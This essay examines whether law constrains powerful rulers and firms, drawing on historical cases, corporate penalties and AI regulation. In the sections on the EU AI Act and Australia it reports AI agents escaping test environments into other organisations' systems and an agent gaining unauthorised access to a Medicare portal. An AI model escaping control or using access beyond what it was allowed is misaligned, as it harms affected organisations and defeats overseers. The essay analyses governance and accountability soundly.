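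Egypt's government nationalised much of the economy in the 1950s and 1960s and later wanted private investors, including foreigners, to return. In 1979 it set up a powerful Supreme Constitutional Court, partly to convince them that their property was safe. The judges protected property, but they also ruled against the government's election laws, which led to the dissolution of parliament in 1987 and again in 1990. President Hosni Mubarak brought the court under control after 2001 by appointing a chief justice from outside it and adding new judges. Until then, a promise made to attract investors had restrained an autocrat for about two decades because it was backed by a court with its own judges and its own reasons to use its powers.

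Other parts of a dictator's constitution are instructions to his officials, who need to know which office outranks which. China's constitution guarantees free speech in one article and proclaims the leadership of the Communist Party in another, and officials know which of the two to act on. Rules about offices, term limits and succession can also reassure a ruler's allies, because they can see when he takes more than they agreed to. A ruler with AI officials could instruct them directly, and if he no longer needed allies, he would have no reason to reassure them. Foreign opinion might then be the main reason left to write a constitution, and foreigners may be satisfied with the text alone.

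A constitution can do little without institutions to enforce it. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria in December 2024, the new authorities quickly adopted a transitional constitution. International IDEA reports that power has nonetheless become concentrated in the executive because the country lacks strong, independent institutions.

### Which bodies would keep their leverage

A right works best when it protects or creates a body that can defend it, but automation may remove the source of that body's strength. Unions are the clearest example. Solidarity, the Polish trade union that began with a shipyard strike in 1980, grew to about ten million members. The government banned it under martial law, but another wave of strikes in 1988 helped push ministers into the negotiations that led to partly free elections. If machines had built the ships and mined the coal, ministers could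 have ignored those strikes. Even with a constitutional right to strike and an organised union, the workers would have had no labour to withhold.

Political parties depend less on their members' labour than on votes, seats in parliament and the right to fill public offices. These matter only if the people or machines running the state treat election results as binding. Myanmar's National League for Democracy won an election, but the army ignored the result. A party in that position might do better if the state ran on AI systems that followed the constitution, but not if those systems obeyed the army.

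Churches may keep more of their influence, since it rests mainly on belief and many have property and followers abroad. But they may use it to support the ruler. The Russian Orthodox Church defended the 2017 law on family violence, and Putin had begun to promote traditional values partly to win back the church's support after protests in 2012. Religious freedom in Russia protected a powerful church that shared many of the government's aims, while the Jehovah's Witnesses, who were few and had no such alliance, lost their legal status.

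Bodies that control something the ruler cannot easily replace, such as a regional government with its own police and taxes or a foreign supplier of chips, are the most likely to keep their leverage. Constitution writers could put some AI systems under such bodies. A parliament with its own computing capacity could check the government's claims. If the state's machines needed an independent court's approval every few months, the court could refuse to renew it. The court's power would not depend on anyone's labour, although Egypt's experience suggests that a ruler would then try to choose its judges.

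## Rulers with overwhelming power who obeyed legal limits

President Mubarak tolerated Egypt's constitutional court for about two decades before he brought it under control. Other rulers have obeyed the law when they most wanted to break it. Their cases are good evidence that law can bind the powerful, provided the rulers could have disobeyed. Whether they could have depends largely on whose help they would have needed.

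### Washington's resignation

In March 1783 George Washington commanded several thousand unpaid soldiers near Newburgh, New York. The war with Britain was almost over, and an anonymous letter urged his officers to keep the army together until they were paid. Washington's commission required him to obey Congress, which was nearly bankrupt and had no other army to protect it. That June about 400 soldiers surrounded the building where Congress met in Philadelphia, and the delegates fled to New Jersey.

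Washington spoke against the letter, and his officers voted to trust Congress. By December he had sent most of the army home, leaving fewer than a thousand soldiers. On 23 December he went before Congress and resigned. To seize power, he would have needed officers willing to march on Congress and someone to feed their men, and the states had their own militias.

The law probably did not hold Washington back. His commission had no end date, so no rule obliged him to resign. He had said for months that he wanted to go home, and in 1782 he had sharply rebuked a colonel who suggested he become king. Because he did not want a throne, his resignation is weak evidence of how strong the rules against taking one were. But he had grown up among people who saw standing armies as a threat to liberty, and those beliefs may be part of the reason he did not want the throne.

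### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under a 1947 law, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, and the union had already postponed the strike for longer than that. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to take the mills. He returned them the same day, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

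Truman would have had difficulty keeping the mills. The company executives who were running them for the government had just won in court. He could have sent soldiers to the gates, and the union might have worked for a government that offered a raise, but banks, suppliers and customers would have had to deal with managers who had no legal authority. Congress had ignored his requests to approve the seizure and could have impeached him, and only about 30 per cent of the public approved of his performance.

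Truman still thought he was right when he wrote his memoirs. He had said before the ruling that he would accept it, so he may have obeyed partly because he thought a president should. Whatever his motive, he gave up something he wanted because a court told him to, which makes this the clearest example of a rule binding a president.

### Nixon and the tapes

In July 1973 a witness told the Senate that President Richard Nixon secretly recorded his conversations. Investigators wanted the tapes, which might show whether he had helped cover up the break-in at the Democratic Party's Watergate offices. Nixon could have burned them before anyone demanded them, though his advisers disagreed about whether that would be a crime. He kept them, and later wrote that he had seen them as insurance in case his aides turned on him.

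That October he ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding the tapes. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox. Public reaction was so fierce that Nixon agreed within days to hand over the first tapes, one of which turned out to have a gap of eighteen and a half minutes.

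On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Nixon to surrender recordings of 64 more conversations. Nixon asked his staff whether the ruling left him any way out, and they said no. His lawyer announced that evening that he would comply. One recording showed that Nixon had tried to use the CIA to stop the FBI's Watergate investigation. When it became public, his last supporters in Congress deserted him, and he resigned on 9 August.

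Nixon could have had a single aide burn the tapes, but he would then have had to survive the reaction. A House committee was already preparing to vote on impeachment, and it approved the first charge three days after the Supreme Court ordered him to hand the tapes over. He also could not count on the army to keep him in office. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger had reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House.

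A ruler may therefore need people's help to break a legal limit and their tolerance afterwards. An AI assistant that would wipe the recordings removes only the need for help. To remove the need for tolerance too, he would need machines that could keep him in office after Congress had voted to remove him.

### Indira Gandhi before and after the Emergency

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, evaded the law in 1975 but obeyed it in 1977. On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found her guilty of electoral malpractice, cancelled her seat in parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. While she appealed, she had the president declare an emergency. Her government jailed more than 100,000 people without trial and censored the press. Parliament then changed the election law and the constitution to protect her seat.

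She did all this in legal form, and she needed many people's help. The president signed the proclamation late at night, and the cabinet approved it the next morning. Police made the arrests. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not use habeas corpus during the emergency. The dissenter, H. R. Khanna, was later passed over for chief justice.

Parliament had extended its own term, so no law required an election before 1978. Gandhi called one anyway in January 1977 and released many of her opponents. Her reasons are still unclear. Officials had reportedly told her that she would win, and she disliked foreign comparisons with dictators. Her party won only 154 of 542 seats, and she lost her own seat. Her government ended the emergency, and she resigned on 22 March.

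Indira Gandhi might have tried to cancel the 1977 election result, but she would have needed the same officials and police to act against a result the whole country had just heard. Her opponents were out of jail, and a senior minister had already left her party. In Weingast's terms, the election had solved her opponents' coordination problem. The law restrained her less in 1975, when she could change it before most people could respond.

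### Lincoln and Jackson

Abraham Lincoln openly ignored a judge. In April 1861, with secessionists in Maryland threatening the railway to Washington, he authorised his generals to suspend habeas corpus along the line. The US Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion but does not specify who may order it. Soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer suspected of burning railway bridges, and held him in Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in charge to produce him in court. The general declined, and guards at the fort turned away the marshal Taney sent.

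Chief Justice Taney held that only Congress could suspend the writ of habeas corpus and sent his opinion to Lincoln, who continued the suspension. In July 1861 Lincoln asked Congress whether he should let "all the laws, but one" go unexecuted to avoid breaking that one, and he also argued that he had not broken it. Congress approved suspension in 1863. Lincoln could ignore Taney because his soldiers agreed that the Union was in danger and Congress did not object. Yet he held the 1864 election on time, although he expected that summer to lose it, and had his cabinet sign a sealed note committing the government to work with the winner.

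Andrew Jackson has a worse reputation for defying the courts than he deserves. He almost certainly never said that Chief Justice John Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it, a line that first appeared in print in the 1860s, long after both men had died. The supposed remark was about *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land and had wrongly imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived there without a state licence.

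The Supreme Court addressed its 1832 judgment in Worcester v. Georgia to Georgia's courts, so President Andrew Jackson had no order to defy. Georgia's courts ignored the judgment, and the Supreme Court's term ended before the justices could do more. Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision was stillborn because the Court could not make Georgia obey, and he was glad of it. But late in 1832 South Carolina claimed the right to cancel federal tariffs, and Jackson did not want Georgia to join it. His allies pressed Georgia's governor to free Samuel Worcester, the missionary who had brought the case. Worcester dropped his case and left prison in January 1833. The ruling did not stop the army from driving the Cherokee west in 1838.

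### Presidents at the end of their terms

Individual cases cannot show how often rulers obey. Term limits make a better test, because they set a date by which a president must leave. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed all attempts to get round them since 2000, covering 234 incumbents in 106 countries, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two-thirds of those succeeded, according to the main result as quoted in Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*. About six of every nine such presidents therefore left without a serious attempt, one tried and failed, and two stayed.

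None of these presidents simply ignored the term limits in their constitutions. Many amended the constitution, as Paul Kagame did in Rwanda. Vladimir Putin handed Russia's presidency to an ally in 2008 and took it back four years later. Evo Morales of Bolivia lost a referendum on running again, and then the country's constitutional court ruled that the term limit violated his rights. Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of Congo stayed for two years after his term ended while his government put off the election.

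These methods suggest that term limits constrained presidents to some extent. A president who could ignore the constitution would not need to win over judges or members of parliament, and winning them over gives his opponents time to organise. In October 2014 Burkina Faso's parliament was due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again after 27 years in power. On the morning of the planned vote, crowds stormed the building and set it on fire, and he fled the country the next day.

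Courts seldom stopped leaders' attempts to get around term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts more often approved them, and suggest that broad popular resistance may work better. Colombia's constitutional court was an exception. It let Álvaro Uribe run for a second term in 2005, but in 2010 it rejected a referendum on allowing a third, even though he was very popular. Uribe accepted the decision and left office. If he had refused, he would still have needed election officials to put his name on the ballot.

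The six in nine rulers who left office quietly are harder to interpret. Some were unpopular and would have lost anyway, and others may have been glad to go. The data also leave out countries whose rulers had already abolished term limits or never accepted any, and those rulers often face the fewest constraints.

### American court orders in 2025 and 2026

The government's failure to turn back the deportation flights in March 2025 was unusual but not unique. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of the administration's first 15 months. District judges found that the administration had violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits over policy, or about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31.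 In 15, higher courts allowed the policy, limited what the trial judge could do about the violation, or both. Scholars and former judges could recall only a few violations in a full term of other recent presidents, though nobody seems to have counted those as carefully.

Higher figures usually measure something else, such as accusations. AlterNet's *'Shocking': New report reveals scope of Trump's 'intentional noncompliance' with courts* cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which officials were accused of defiance in about a third of more than 160 lawsuits with substantive rulings. Many of those accusations may have come from the people suing the government, and judges may not have agreed with them.

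Most recorded violations come from immigration detention, where detainees individually ask judges to review their imprisonment. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, found 300 cases with violations by early April 2026. In 143 of them the government missed a judge's deadline for filing something, sometimes by only an hour. In 110 it did not release a detainee on time, and in eight it deported people whom judges had ordered it to keep in the country. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) counted at least 740 immigration cases with violations by late June. The two counts used different methods, so the difference between them does not show how fast violations were increasing.

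Judges disagree with the government about the cause of the violations. Davis Vanguard's *Federal Judges Confront DOJ’s Growing Noncompliance Amid Mass Deportation Push* (2026) reports that the Justice Department admitted more than 50 violations across 547 New Jersey cases in a little over two months and said that none was intentional. The number of immigration officers had more than doubled by then. Software that tracked every deadline could prevent many of these lapses, but missed deadlines would not explain why officials moved 17 detainees from New Jersey to other states after judges had forbidden it.

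Pompilio and Wittes found that judges almost always got the government to comply eventually, usually by threatening contempt. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes a case in which Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, ordered the acting head of the immigration agency to appear in person. The agency released the detainee, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing. He attached a list of 96 orders that officials had violated in 74 cases since the start of that year. But hardly anyone was punished, and in most cases the courts never found out who was responsible. An official who delays can therefore hold someone unlawfully for another week at little personal risk.

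### The order protecting Anthropic

In the Anthropic case, the U.S. government tried to punish an AI company that would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin's order of 26 March 2026 blocked the Pentagon's supply chain designation and, Fortune (2026) reports, President Trump's directive telling all agencies to stop using the company's products. The order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gave the government until 6 April to certify that it was complying.

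At first it was unclear whether the Pentagon would obey the injunction. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban remained in force. But GSA, the agency that manages much of the government's purchasing, put Anthropic back on its systems. According to Mondaq's summary, the government reported in April that it had withdrawn its earlier guidance and restored access to the company's products. At least the civilian agencies, then, changed their conduct because of a court order.

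The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which the company had to challenge in a different court. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. On this reasoning, a model's willingness to refuse can be a lawful ground for excluding it, which is a problem for anyone hoping that such models will restrain governments.

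The government obeyed the first order and got much of what it wanted through the second law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the full court has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

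### Which cases become famous

Famous cases make the law look weaker than it is. Historians write about Truman giving back the steel mills, but not about a president who dropped a plan because his lawyers told him it was illegal. Breaches also get more news coverage than obedience, yet in about seven of every eight lawsuits that blocked a Trump policy, no judge had found that the administration violated the court's order.

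Other biases make the law look stronger. Judges can avoid giving orders they expect a ruler to ignore. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice Marshall held that William Marbury had a right to the judicial post he was suing for, but that the Court had no power to order James Madison, Jefferson's secretary of state, to give it to him. The Supreme Court did not rule that the army could not try civilians where ordinary courts were open until 1866, a year after the Civil War had ended. Rulers who rewrite a rule instead of disobeying it, as Indira Gandhi did in 1975, do not appear on a list of those who disobeyed.

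The rulers who obeyed also had less power than their offices implied. Washington's army was going home, Truman was unpopular, Nixon faced impeachment, and Indira Gandhi had just lost an election. All of them depended on other people's consent, so their cases show only how law can bind a ruler who needs that consent.

Their subordinates also had their own reasons to be careful. O'Keefe points out that soldiers and civil servants lack many of the legal protections a president has. Several of Nixon's closest aides went to prison over Watergate, while his successor pardoned him. An aide who helped burn the tapes would have risked prison for Nixon's benefit, a risk a machine would not have faced.

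The United States came closest to overwhelming power between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. It did not use them to force the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe, but law may have had little to do with that. No treaty banned the weapons, and Truman had other reasons to hold back. He called the bomb a weapon for killing women and children, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. The American advantage was also smaller than it appeared, because in mid-1948 the country had only about 50 bombs, and each took dozens of specialists about two days to assemble.

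## Whether firms too large or essential to punish can be held to law

Unlike an aide who breaks the law for a president, a company cannot go to prison, so the law mostly tries to restrain it by making offences unprofitable. This is hard when the company is very large or the public relies on it.

### When a penalty is big enough

The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters a firm that cares only about money if

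*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the firm will have to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. If dumping waste saves a factory €10 million and inspectors catch one dumper in ten, the fine has to exceed €100 million.

Legislators usually cap fines, and what a large firm gains by breaking the law can exceed the cap. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €40 billion therefore faces a fine of at most €1.2 billion. If it thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is €0.3 billion, less than three days' sales. Delaying a new model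 by a month to finish the required safety work could easily cost more.

Harsh penalties can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as a bank's depositors or a factory's workers. Officials who want to spare them may impose much less than the legal maximum, and a firm that expects this will not be deterred by the maximum. The table shows how likely a fine must be to deter the firm in the example if officials would impose the full €1.2 billion, and if they would impose at most €0.4 billion.

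| Gain from the breach | Chance needed, fine of €1.2 billion | Chance needed, fine of €0.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| €0.1 billion | over 8% | over 25% |
| €0.3 billion | over 25% | over 75% |
| €0.6 billion | over 50% | impossible |
| €1.5 billion | impossible | impossible |

A cap on fines set as a percentage of turnover at least grows with the firm. But the AI Act uses the previous year's turnover, so if a firm triples its sales in a year, a 3 per cent cap amounts to only 1 per cent of its current sales. Fixed caps weaken much faster as a firm grows. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which a firm with $40 billion in annual sales takes in about every 13 minutes.

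### An accounting firm and a bank

In March 2002 American prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts. A jury convicted the firm in June. The fine was only $500,000, but clients had already begun to leave, and a convicted firm could not audit public companies. Nearly all of Andersen's 28,000 or so employees in the United States had to find other jobs, though few had worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

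Prosecutors became warier of charging large firms and made more use of deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file charges and drop them after a few years if the company pays a penalty and reforms. In December 2012 HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, admitted that its poor controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid about $1.9 billion under such an agreement, roughly five weeks' profit before tax, and prosecutors charged none of its executives over the laundering. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said that criminal charges would almost certainly have cost HSBC its American licence and would have destabilised the banking system. Republican congressional staff reported in 2016 that the department's leaders had overruled specialist prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank.

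In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because charges might damage the national or even the world economy. Two months later he told a House committee that no bank was too big to jail.

Law professor Brandon Garrett, who wrote *Too Big to Jail* (2014), collected data on about 300 deferred prosecution and similar agreements with companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged employees in only about a third of these cases, and most of the people charged were not top executives. Prosecutors may have been lenient, but it can also be hard to prove that any one person in a large company knew enough to be guilty. Either way, executives who do not expect to be prosecuted have less reason to care about a fine on the company, because shareholders pay it.

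### Boeing and Google

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. Only about a tenth of that sum was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged one employee, a test pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

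Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken its promise to improve compliance. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms in December 2024, partly because they gave him too little say over an independent monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department agreed to drop the case in exchange for about $1.1 billion in payments and investment. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he thought the new deal did not do enough to keep passengers safe.

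Boeing is one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and one of the Pentagon's biggest suppliers. That probably helped it but does not explain everything, since prosecutors were ready to seek a conviction in 2024. Strikingly little happened after Boeing breached the first agreement, and a deferred prosecution restrains a company only if it believes prosecutors will go back to court.

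In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying other companies to make it their default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on such payments in 2021. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Mehta instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He let it keep paying for default placement, partly because ending the payments could badly hurt browser makers, phone makers and their customers. He also had legal reasons for restraint, and he thought AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition. Google's share price rose about 9 per cent the day after the September ruling. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

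### Large firms that lost

Size has not always protected firms from the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil, which had controlled most American oil refining, to split into 34 companies. AT&T had about a million employees when the government sued to break it up. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the case dropped because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network. William Baxter, the Justice Department's head of antitrust, continued the case, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

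Breaking up AT&T did not cut off anyone's phone service, because the same engineers kept the same lines working under new owners. Neither this break-up nor Standard Oil's was a punishment in the usual sense. John D. Rockefeller grew richer as his shares rose, and AT&T gained the freedom to enter the computer business. But the break-ups took away the structure that had given both companies their power, which a fine would not have done.

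Convictions also do less damage than the Andersen case suggests. Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted in federal court between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay $8.9 billion, more than its profit for the previous year. President François Hollande had raised the case with President Obama. New York's banking regulator let the bank keep its licence, and the bank went on operating.

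Prosecutors may convict only the companies they expect to survive, in which case Markoff's result shows good judgment rather than low risk. The BNP Paribas case suggests instead that officials can often punish a firm without harming bystanders if they plan for it. When prosecutors gave HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement eighteen months earlier, they treated the loss of a licence as an almost automatic result of charging a bank.

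### Europe's first use of the AI Act

The first serious test of whether the law can bind AI companies came in 2026, after AI agents from several developers broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, and its AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety testing and monitoring, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine.

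Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the breakouts at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answers that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have another argument, because it disclosed that attack in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

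On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that this was because the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, although the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. This lowers *p* in the deterrence condition, because a regulator that relies on companies' reports cannot punish breaches that the companies have missed or kept quiet about.

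By early December the Commission had fined neither company over the breakouts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the delay is not yet evidence that the companies are too important to punish.

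### The American investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating the same two companies. News of the inquiry came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). In October an FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had issued subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and reportedly plans to question top executives.

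The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue. The threat of a fine is therefore much smaller for a company considering its first offence than for a repeat offender. The agency's independence is also open to question, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American industry leadership than with regulation. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October do not answer to the president.

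### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has said it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by Head Topics, a weak source that republishes other outlets' news, reports that OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a low-level public inbox. It also reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent had broken no current law.

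Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason. If the report is right, OpenAI's size had little to do with the outcome. Australian law had no offence that fitted an agent acting without anyone's instruction, so the penalty, *F*, was zero whatever the chance of detection, and a company with ten employees would also have avoided charges.

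Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian government's plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that refuse independent checks or do not report incidents quickly. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm that reasonable steps would have stopped. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the harm. Legislation is due in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

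In October, a parliamentary committee urged the government to place independent experts inside AI companies, and it published its final report soon afterwards. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee would stop regulators from using a company's own incident reports to penalise it, but would still let them investigate independently. The proposal gives up some punishment in order to detect more breaches. If a company that hides a breach has a 10 per cent chance of paying a €1.2 billion fine, hiding costs it €120 million on average, so it will report only if reporting costs less. The protection would be too generous if it let a company break the rules every month and report itself each time.

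### Where dependence stops a regulator

Governments want what AI companies sell. Australia hopes AI will raise its stagnant productivity, and Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, told AAP's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) that heavy penalties could deter investment. The obvious model for the new fines is the maximum of A$109.2 million that the government has proposed for social media companies, which is about 16 hours' revenue for a firm with A$60 billion in annual sales. Shen also said that AI companies could abandon a market as small as Australia more easily than a large one. This further limits fines, because a company will not pay more to stay in a country than it expects to earn there. If it leaves, the regulator can probably collect only from assets that remain in the country.

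The EU is a much larger market, so a company's threat to leave is less believable there. The EU's difficulty is with the US government. Trump has accused the EU of using technology laws against American firms, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could raise tensions. The Commission may have to weigh one fine against the cost of new tariffs on unrelated industries.

Dependence on a company should not stop a regulator from asking it questions or imposing a fine it can pay out of profits, since customers keep their service. Dependence becomes decisive when the remedy is to switch a model off. The AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose, for illustration, that one model is worth €100 million a day to its European users, and the Commission thinks that suspending it for 30 days would prevent €1 billion of harm. If users had no alternative,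 the suspension would cost them €3 billion, and the Commission would probably not order it. If rival models could replace more than two-thirds of the value, users would lose less than €1 billion, and suspension would be worthwhile. In a real case, the regulator's power would also depend on how good the substitutes are.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits this pattern. The Pentagon could order Claude out of its systems because other companies also sell it AI. A safety regulator would find this harder, because the 2026 breakouts involved agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. If the regulator suspended every company that had broken the same rule, it would remove the substitutes too. It could instead suspend them one at a time, or restrict one dangerous use of each model and allow the others.

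Regulators also need the companies' knowledge to tell whether safety claims are true. Without it, they have to accept the claims or guess. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants a separate regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and suspend services. In Australia, Prins Ralson, who heads the professional body for technology workers, asked where the people able to test the models would come from.

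A government's dependence on an AI company would be worst if its regulators and courts ran on the company's models, since switching off those models would also halt the case against the company. The government could avoid this by using a different supplier for its regulators and courts than for the rest of its work, or by keeping a model it could run on its own computers.

Prosecuting individuals avoids most of these problems, because a model keeps running while its developer's chief executive stands trial. Such prosecutions are difficult for the reason Garrett's data suggest, and AI agents make them harder, since executives may truthfully say they did not know what an agent was doing. Australia's proposed offence would remove that excuse for companies but not for the people who run them. A law could also reach those people by giving a named executive a personal duty to take reasonable precautions,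 as British financial regulation has done for senior bankers since 2016.

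## Whether international law constrains dominant states

International law consists of treaties and of customs that states accept as binding, and it has never had an enforcer above the strongest states. A state can use its police to bring a banker to trial, but no police force could arrest the United States or China. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, can rule against a great power. If the loser ignores the ruling, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to act, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto any action.

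### Why states comply at all

The American law professor Louis Henkin observed in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that almost all nations keep almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. Airliners cross borders on agreed routes, and even hostile governments leave each other's ambassadors alone. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner replied in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that law explains little of this. They argue that states comply when they have no wish to do otherwise, when everyone gains from a common practice, when a partner would retaliate, or when a stronger state forces them to. A treaty can help by spelling out what counts as cheating, but a state will abandon it once it no longer serves its interests. If they are right, most of the compliance Henkin described would have happened without the rules.

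Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, argued in 1997 that international rules can change what a government is able to do at home. Governments argue over a rule, a court or conference interprets it, and officials then write it into statutes, manuals and training. In 2006 the US Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush's military trials of terrorism suspects violated the Geneva Conventions, which Congress had made part of military law. Within days the Pentagon told its staff to apply the relevant article to all detainees. A foreign court could not have forced this change. Koh's process relies on a country's own judges, lawyers and officers, so it would weaken if a ruler replaced them with obedient AI systems.

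Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that law can be enforced without police. Medieval Iceland had courts but no officials to carry out their judgments, so private people shunned or pursued those whom the courts condemned. States today often do something similar by denying a rule-breaker the benefits of membership, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members may trade certain chemicals only with other members, and they can enforce the protocol's limits without force by taking away a violator's trading rights.

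In *Law for States*, Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue that constitutional law shares every feature that makes international law look dubious, because it also tries to govern the state that would have to enforce it. Daryl Levinson extended the comparison in *Law for Leviathan* (2024).

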